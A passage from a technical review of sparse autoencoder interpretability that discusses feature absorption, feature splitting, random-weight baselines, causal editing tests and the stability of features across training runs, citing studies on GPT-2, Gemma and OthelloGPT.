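To look for combinations in a text SAE's decoder, Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small and trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 parts. The direction of a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

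The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, as one would expect if large SAEs combine what small ones keep separate. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature probably contains information that its parts don't. The feature is useful to a reader who cares about Einstein, but its recall is close to zero when a tester uses it to detect "scientist" or "German".

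### Larger SAEs and feature splitting

Representing combinations takes extra features, which a larger SAE has. A larger SAE can also divide one broad concept among several features, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it, one each for base64 letters, base64 digits and base64-encoded ASCII text.

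Larger SAEs also learn features that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues separated the two effects with eight SAEs for GPT-2 small that had between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. If a feature's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, adding it usually lowered the error, so it contributed new information. Adding a more similar feature usually raised the error, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

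As an SAE grows, it can gain good classifiers from new features and lose others to splitting. The net effect depends on the concepts. Leask and colleagues tested single features on eight datasets, for tasks such as identifying the sentiment of reviews and the language of a text, and found that the effect of size was "complex and dataset dependent". They doubt that any single size is right for every task, and advise trying several for the task at hand.

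A split can be harmless for a reader and still lower the SAE's count by one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens beginning with a lowercase l and another for those beginning with a capital L. Both are easy to find and understand. But if 70% of the tokens beginning with the letter are lowercase, a perfect lowercase feature has an AUROC of only 0.85 for the letter as a whole.

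### The S feature that skips "short"

*A is for Absorption* is mainly about *feature absorption*, a problem that is harder to see. A feature appears to represent a general concept but doesn't activate on some clear examples of it, because more specific features activate on them instead.

Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their concept because the right label is always clear. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words, each followed by its first letter, and ended with a word whose letter was missing. They recorded the activations at that last word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, holding back a fifth of the data for testing. For each probe, they then picked the feature with the most similar encoder direction in each SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Choosing the feature by its performance as a classifier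 gave similar results.

No SAE matched the F1 of the probes. To find out why, the researchers examined an SAE with 16,000 features at layer 3. Its feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

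The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But the feature is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction. The researchers set features to zero and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the average for the other letters. For "short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they took the probe direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of the feature made no significant difference. So for this word, the first-letter information was in the feature for "short".

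### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption is a special case of the argument about blue squares. The word "short" starts with S, so the combination "short but doesn't start with S" never occurs. The SAE therefore needs only two features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S but isn't short". Switching to combinations requires no extra feature here, whereas it required a third feature with the coloured shapes.

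Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The S feature's encoder subtracts $\delta$ times the "short" direction, and the "short" feature's decoder direction includes $\delta$ times the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are "short" and $q$ the share that are other S words, the average total activation is

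$$p\,(2 - \delta) + q$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof lets the decoder direction for "short" grow longer as it takes on more of the S direction, although many SAEs hold every direction at length 1. The result survives that restriction. The "short" feature then has to be more active to compensate, and the average becomes

$$p\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right) + q$$

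This falls from $2p + q$ with no absorption to about $1.41p + q$ with complete absorption.

The researchers also produced absorption on artificial data with four true features and an SAE of the same size. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped firing whenever both were present.

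Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, the corresponding SAE feature sometimes still fired weakly, for example at 0.22 instead of 1. With a high firing threshold, an activation of 0.22 counts as a miss, which lowers recall and F1. AUROC hardly changes, because 0.22 still ranks above all the negatives at zero.

### How much absorption is there?

Chanin and colleagues measured the rate of absorption for each letter as follows:

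1. Start with the best feature for the letter and keep adding features as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. This prevents ordinary splits, such as the one between l and L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens on which none of these features fires although the probe gives the right answer.
3. For each of these tokens, find the feature whose removal does the most damage to the model's answer. Count an absorption if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and the damage exceeds that of the next feature by at least 1.0 on the scale of the model's raw scores.
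4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose these cut-offs by inspecting examples. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they had trained on two other models. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with a lower L0. The true rate is probably higher than the measured rate because the method doesn't count cases where several features share the absorption or where the main feature still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

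Absorption may be worse for a count on running text than for a test on a list of words. Templeton and colleagues' results suggest that common words are the most likely to have their own features. If so, a general feature will tend to skip those words, which each appear many times in ordinary text. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The explanation in terms of general and specific concepts may be too simple. Zhang and colleagues repeated the first-letter test on 168,964 tokens. In one SAE with about 4,000 features, the S feature missed 682 tokens. A feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. About half the tokens that activated the absorbing features began with some other letter. Many of these features stood for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Zhang and colleagues conclude that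 absorption can arise when two of the model's concepts overlap, even if neither contains the other.

They also found that in SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations, the general feature usually has a positive value on the tokens it misses and fails to fire only because other features have larger values. Gao and colleagues' probe loss would reflect these positive values, but a count based on the final activations would not.

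### Letting several features serve one concept

Combinations, splits and absorption all leave a concept spread over features that are each too narrow. An obvious remedy is to score a small group of features together. Board reconstruction does this for a whole game position, and two studies from 2026 do it for one concept at a time.

Klotz and colleagues tried this on their images of birds and everyday scenes. Their method builds a group one feature at a time and predicts that the concept is present if *any* feature in the group fires. After choosing a feature, it removes the positives that feature covers, so the next one has to cover others. It stops when adding another feature no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group has three features.

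To choose each feature, the researchers recommend a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision $P$ than to recall $R$:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

A feature with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 scores 0.56, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. Ordinary F1 would reverse their order, scoring them 0.33 and 0.5. Precision matters more here because later features can cover the examples that a narrow one misses, but nothing can cancel a false firing.

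Groups scored higher than single features for all four SAE designs and on both sets of images, but well below linear probes. How the group was chosen mattered. Picking ten features by their individual F1 alone lowered the score of one 256-feature SAE to 0.08, because the false firings added up, while the sequential method kept it at 0.34. (Both figures are after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE.) With up to 20 features allowed, half the bird concepts needed no more than five.

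Better matches could still be coincidences, so Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change only one labelled property and tested whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For birds, SAEs with better matches also tended to respond better to the edits, and this link was stronger for groups of features than for single features. For everyday scenes, there was almost no link for groups.

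An example from the researchers shows a limit of the method. They suggest that "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for the belly region. The concept requires both features to fire, but a rule that accepts either one would label every bird with a visible belly as having a striped belly.

Zhang and colleagues tested that kind of rule. They ranked features by their individual F1 and predicted that the concept was present only when *all* of the top few fired. These are some of their results for SAEs with a ReLU encoder:

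| Concept | Data | Features combined | F1, one feature | F1, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster surrounded by others | Artificial points | 7 | 0.405 | 0.887 |
| Tench (a fish) | Images | 5 | 0.446 | 0.768 |
| One-star review | Text | 3 | 0.541 | 0.590 |

The gain can never be negative, because the researchers report whichever number of features scored best. For the text, it is small.

Geometry partly explains the large gain from combining features on artificial data. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, but a concept surrounded by others needs a boundary on every side. A linear probe also has only one boundary, so Huben's procedure would drop such a concept from the denominator. Combining features also helped with a cluster that a single boundary can separate, because the SAE had no feature with its boundary in the right place.

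Requiring every feature in a group to fire raises precision and lowers recall, so it helps when the features are too broad. In very sparse SAEs, where features tend to be narrow, requiring more of them to fire usually lowered F1. The type of SAE also matters. Among ReLU SAEs, combining several features gave the best score for 13 of the 15 image and text concepts. But when the comparison also included SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations, a single feature from one of these gave the best score for 12 of the 15.

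### The cost of allowing more features

With enough features, the test stops being about features at all. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations $\hat{x}$ computes $v \cdot \hat{x}$ for some direction $v$. Since $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the decoder directions,

$$v \cdot \hat{x} = v \cdot c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,(v \cdot d_i)$$

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the SAE's features. So if a probe can find a concept in the reconstructed activations, a linear classifier can find it in the full set of features, even if no individual feature means anything. A test that lets the classifier use all the features mostly measures how much information the SAE has preserved, which reconstruction error already measures with less computation.

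Allowing even two or three features per concept makes a lucky match more likely. An SAE with 1,024 features offers 1,024 single-feature candidates for each concept, 523,776 pairs, and over 178 million groups of three. A method that adds features one by one examines only a fraction of these, but it still has many more chances to find a lucky match than a test limited to single features. On some tests, fully trained SAEs already score only slightly higher than SAEs with partly random weights. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse probing comparison, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69.

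Still, Chanin's audit of SAEBench gives some reason to allow more than one feature. On artificial data, the rank correlation between sparse probing accuracy and the recovery of the true directions changed with the number of features allowed:

| Concept | 1 feature | 4 features | 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| A combination of two or three true features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |

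Testing with 16 SAE features is too many when the concept is a single true feature, because the scores then bunch near the maximum. But if the concept is a combination of features, good SAEs score poorly on a one-feature test because they keep its parts separate, and allowing more features ranks them better. With ordinary text, nobody knows which concepts on the list are single features and which are combinations.

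One way to handle this is to report two counts, one for single features and one for groups of up to three, each next to the result for an untrained SAE. If a concept fails with one feature but passes with three, and the untrained SAE shows no such gain, splitting or absorption is a likely cause. But a few extra features won't be enough to recover every absorbed concept. In some of the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the letter's main feature had missed, so restoring most of the recall would take dozens of features for individual words.

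## Why a high count can mislead

A count can be too high as well as too low. Features can pass by chance on rare concepts, though enough positive examples will mostly prevent this. Even with more data, a feature may respond to a different concept that usually occurs with the one on the list, or it may track the right concept without affecting what the model does. A high count also means little if an SAE with random weights gets nearly the same one.

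### Stand-in concepts

For example, Huben's apparent features for legal moves were really features for "empty". Suppose a square is empty in 200 out of 1,000 positions, and a move there is legal in 120 of those 200. A perfect feature for "empty" fires in all 120 positions where the move is legal and in 80 of the other 880. Its AUROC for "legal" is 0.95, which passes a cut-off of 0.9, although the feature doesn't distinguish legal moves to an empty square from illegal ones.

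A tester can expose this by scoring the feature only on the 200 positions where the square is empty. The feature fires in all of them, so its AUROC falls to 0.5, while a real feature for legal moves would still score close to 1. The same method works for any concept A with a suspected stand-in B. The tester scores the feature for A on inputs where B is true and, if A can occur without B, separately on inputs where B is false. For example, a real fake-news feature would have to separate true from false reports both among texts about conspiracy theories and among texts about other subjects.

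F1 needs more care here because removing the positions with a filled square leaves the "empty" feature's F1 at 0.75. The feature is correctly inactive at all of those positions, and F1 doesn't count correct inactivity. But legal moves are much more common among the remaining positions, so the F1 of a feature that is always on rises from 0.21 to 0.75, and the "empty" feature is no better than one that is always on. The linear probe should be tested the same way, because if it fails too, the activations may not contain the concept in a form that a single feature could detect.

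Karvonen found a larger effect in chess. An SAE trained on the activations after the chess model's first layer scored 0.01 on board reconstruction, as expected, since linear probes find very little about the board there. When Karvonen also counted pieces that were still on their starting squares, the score rose to 0.52. An SAE can reach that score by tracking little more than how far the game has gone. Leaving out the starting squares removes this shortcut. Leaving out both starting squares and blank squares lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

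The stage of the game could also inflate scores for "empty" in Othello, since the board fills up as the game goes on. Huben left out the first and last few turns, which reduces this effect a little. Scoring each feature only among positions with the same number of moves would be a stricter check.

These checks work only for stand-ins that the tester has thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues found the full stops in the ChatGPT texts by looking at what a feature responded to, and there is probably no substitute for this kind of inspection. If two concepts always occur together in the data, no subset can separate them, so the tester has to make new examples, as Klotz and colleagues did when they edited photographs of birds.

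### SAEs with random parts

If high scores show that an SAE has learned good features, an SAE that can't learn them should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on language models by keeping parts of each SAE random during training. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only each feature's threshold and its decoder direction.
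- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The evaluations included explained variance, sparse probing and a test of feature descriptions. In that test, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 features from the texts that activated the feature most. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature.

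In the last test, causal editing, the researchers replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The aim was for the model to place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

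| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the description test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current tests therefore can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

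"Match" overstates the result, because the conclusion compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The researchers also made 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds each. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on single-feature probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

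The editing scores are also close to what an edit with no effect would get. Such an edit would score about 0.5 because it leaves all the other facts unchanged, and the frozen decoder scored 0.55. In the other two settings, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could match them with almost no effect.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $u$ the direction of some concept. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so $r$ and $u$ are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The feature can then move to

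$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Huben considered 0.6 enough for an almost perfect classifier in Othello. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given concept, but a feature may not need to get that close. Their results with a tighter limit are better evidence. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a feature can reach only about 0.31 with a concept that is perpendicular to its start, yet probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

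The frozen random encoder is the most relevant baseline for a count of good classifiers, because the count depends only on what the encoder computes. This baseline's probing accuracy was 0.08 below the trained SAE's in both layers of Gemma and about 0.05 below in Llama, so training the encoder does help. But guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and at layer 12 the baseline closes more than 60% of the gap between guessing and the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high baseline scores to the number of features, since some of tens of thousands are bound to correlate with a concept.

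They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and looking at the gap on each test separately. For a count, this would mean reporting the frozen encoder's number next to the trained SAE's. If the trained SAE has good classifiers for 140 concepts and the frozen encoder has them for 90, only the difference of 50 is evidence that training the encoder helped.

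### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs normally but on language models with random weights. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In other versions, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) or used the model as it was before any training. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

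A language model then described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the version that received noise was near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low.

Features from random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, such as "papers", "trainers" or "small", while those from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A plausible explanation is that a random network transforms the vector for "papers" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still learn to recognise it. Such features are easy to describe and would also do well in a count whose concepts are particular words. An SAE trained on a random model might well pass the test for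 some of Kantamneni and colleagues' two-word terms, such as "credit card".

This seems to conflict with the board-game study, where SAEs trained on a random chess model scored close to zero on board reconstruction. The more likely reason is that a knight's position depends on many earlier moves, which a model has to learn to combine, whereas the word "papers" is already in the input. Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explain the difference, because SAEs are trained to find sparse patterns and many concepts in language are rare, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be. But en passant is rare, and the SAE on the random chess model still had no useful feature for it.

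Randomizing the SAE's weights is a different control from randomizing the model's weights, and the two can give different results for the same concept. A trained chess model's activations contain the board even if the SAE is random, and the model's neurons recover much of it without an SAE. A random SAE is therefore the right baseline for a claim about SAE training, but a claim about what the language model has learned needs a random model.

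Both kinds of claim are easier to test with concepts that can't be identified from a single token. The subset method also helps. If a tester scores a feature for the metal lead only on occurrences of the word "lead", a feature that responds to the word regardless of its meaning gets an AUROC of about 0.5. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how widely a feature's activations are spread across different tokens. This measure distinguished their trained models from their random ones when the description scores did not.

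### Tracking a concept without affecting the output

A feature can be a good classifier for a concept even if the model doesn't use the information. In the last two layers of OthelloGPT, for example, editing the board representation no longer changes the model's moves. A feature in those layers that classified a square correctly in every position would still pass the test. It could help describe the activations accurately, but changing it would not affect the model's moves.

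Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested classification and control on the same features. In their task, the model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that solve this task.

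The researchers described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S), who appears twice, and which of the two names comes first. From labelled sentences they built a *supervised dictionary*, a set of directions with one for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the overall average $\bar{a}$. The dictionary then approximates any activation as

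$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Makelov and colleagues changed Mary to Anna by subtracting Mary's direction and adding Anna's. They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when it received the real activations from a sentence about Anna. With the supervised dictionary, the two answers matched more than 80% of the time, so a short list of directions can control the model well on this task.

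They then trained some SAEs on sentences from the task and others on ordinary web text, and tested both in three ways:

1. *Reconstruction:* does the model still solve the task with the SAE's rebuilt activations?
2. *Control:* can an edit to a few features change one attribute? A search algorithm chose the features for each sentence, whether or not they had a clear meaning.
3. *Interpretability:* how high is each feature's F1 for an attribute, or for a combination such as one of several names in first position?

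The SAEs trained on web text did well on interpretability because many of their features had a high F1 and the concepts fitted what researchers already knew about each part of the model. But matches were easier to find because the list of possible concepts included groups of up to 30 names, so a feature could match "one of these 30 names".

Control was much worse. Edits to these SAEs often had no clear effect until they changed 32 or more features, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. With the supervised dictionary, it was enough to remove one direction and add another. In SAEs trained on the task itself, editing two to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object.

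Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random values. These had much worse control than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, so this test can detect random directions. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, whose many good classifiers had given them no advantage in control over random directions. (The frozen SAEs did have the benefit of training on the task's own sentences.)

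Classification scores were still somewhat useful for finding features that matter. In the SAEs trained on the task, keeping only features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features caused much of the expected damage. Using F1 to choose which features to edit also worked nearly as well as using the search algorithm.

The number of good classifiers can be a poor guide to a concept's importance. In one part of the model, removing either the indirect object or the subject had about the same effect on the output, but the SAEs had good features for many indirect objects and few subjects. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, SAEs learned more features for subjects. The researchers call this effect *feature occlusion*.

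The study covers one task and one small model, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. Makelov reported in a later 2024 paper, which Heap and colleagues cite, that SAEs match supervised features for steering on the same task. So poor control probably isn't inherent in SAEs. Still, labelled data gave better control in the first study, and it usually gives better classifiers too.

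Choosing the right features may make SAEs better at steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored each feature on how well it captures a pattern in the input and on whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few features scored highly on both. Leaving out features with low output scores made steering two to three times better and competitive with supervised methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports that SAEs can outperform simple steering baselines.

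Counting good classifiers tests only how features respond to the input, which is enough for monitoring a concept. Anyone who wants to explain or change the model's behaviour also needs to test how the features affect its output. In Othello, a tester could change the activation of a feature for "this square is empty" and check whether the model's predicted moves change to match. A report could then give the number of concepts with a good classifier and the number whose classifier also has the expected effect. Causal tests need validation too, since one of the concept-removal tests in SAEBench ranked a perfect SAE below many trained ones.

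### Features outside the list

Because the count excludes features that match nothing on the list, it can leave nearly all of a large SAE unexamined. If a tester counted good classifiers for the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues in their 131,000-feature SAE, more than 99.9% of the features would not affect the result.

Automatically describing a random sample of features would cover the rest of the SAE, but features from random models can also get high description scores. The deletion test by Makelov and colleagues is a useful addition. The tester removes every feature without a good match on the list of concepts and measures how well the model still works. On a narrow task, a good result means the listed concepts account for most of what the SAE contributes. On ordinary text, keeping only the features that match a list of a hundred concepts would surely leave the model unable to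 predict much, which would show how little of the SAE the count had examined.

### Would another run find the same features?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and paired up the features of the SAEs. They treated two features as the same if their encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. Only 42% of features recurred in SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

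Some of the features that failed to recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to word fragments.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and compared decoder directions only. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the rule for a match is looser, and perhaps also because the SAEs are smaller. The type of SAE matters too:

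| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

More training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

A count can hide this kind of instability. Suppose each of 60 concepts independently has a 50% chance of getting a good classifier in any run. Nearly all runs will then have a count between 22 and 38, which looks fairly stable, but two runs will have only about 15 good classifiers in common. Huben's map of ten runs avoids this problem by showing how often each square had a good classifier. A similar table could accompany any count.

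Features that don't recur across runs may still carry information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy roughly the same low-dimensional region of the activation space, although their directions differ. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently, and their features for it recurred only about 25% of the time. A concept in such a region could have a good classifier in one run and none in another, even if both SAEs preserved the information.

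Unstable features also seem to matter less than stable ones. They fire less often, and their descriptions mention word fragments more than three times as often. Removing them does much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers remove four times as many.

Measuring recurrence can also reveal that a model is random. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features' descriptions could still score well. They also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and were competitive with them on SAEBench, so stability need not reduce quality.

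A feature that recurs across runs can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the training loss, so different runs may well learn the same absorbed features. Features matched by direction can also affect the model's output differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether their effects match. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.
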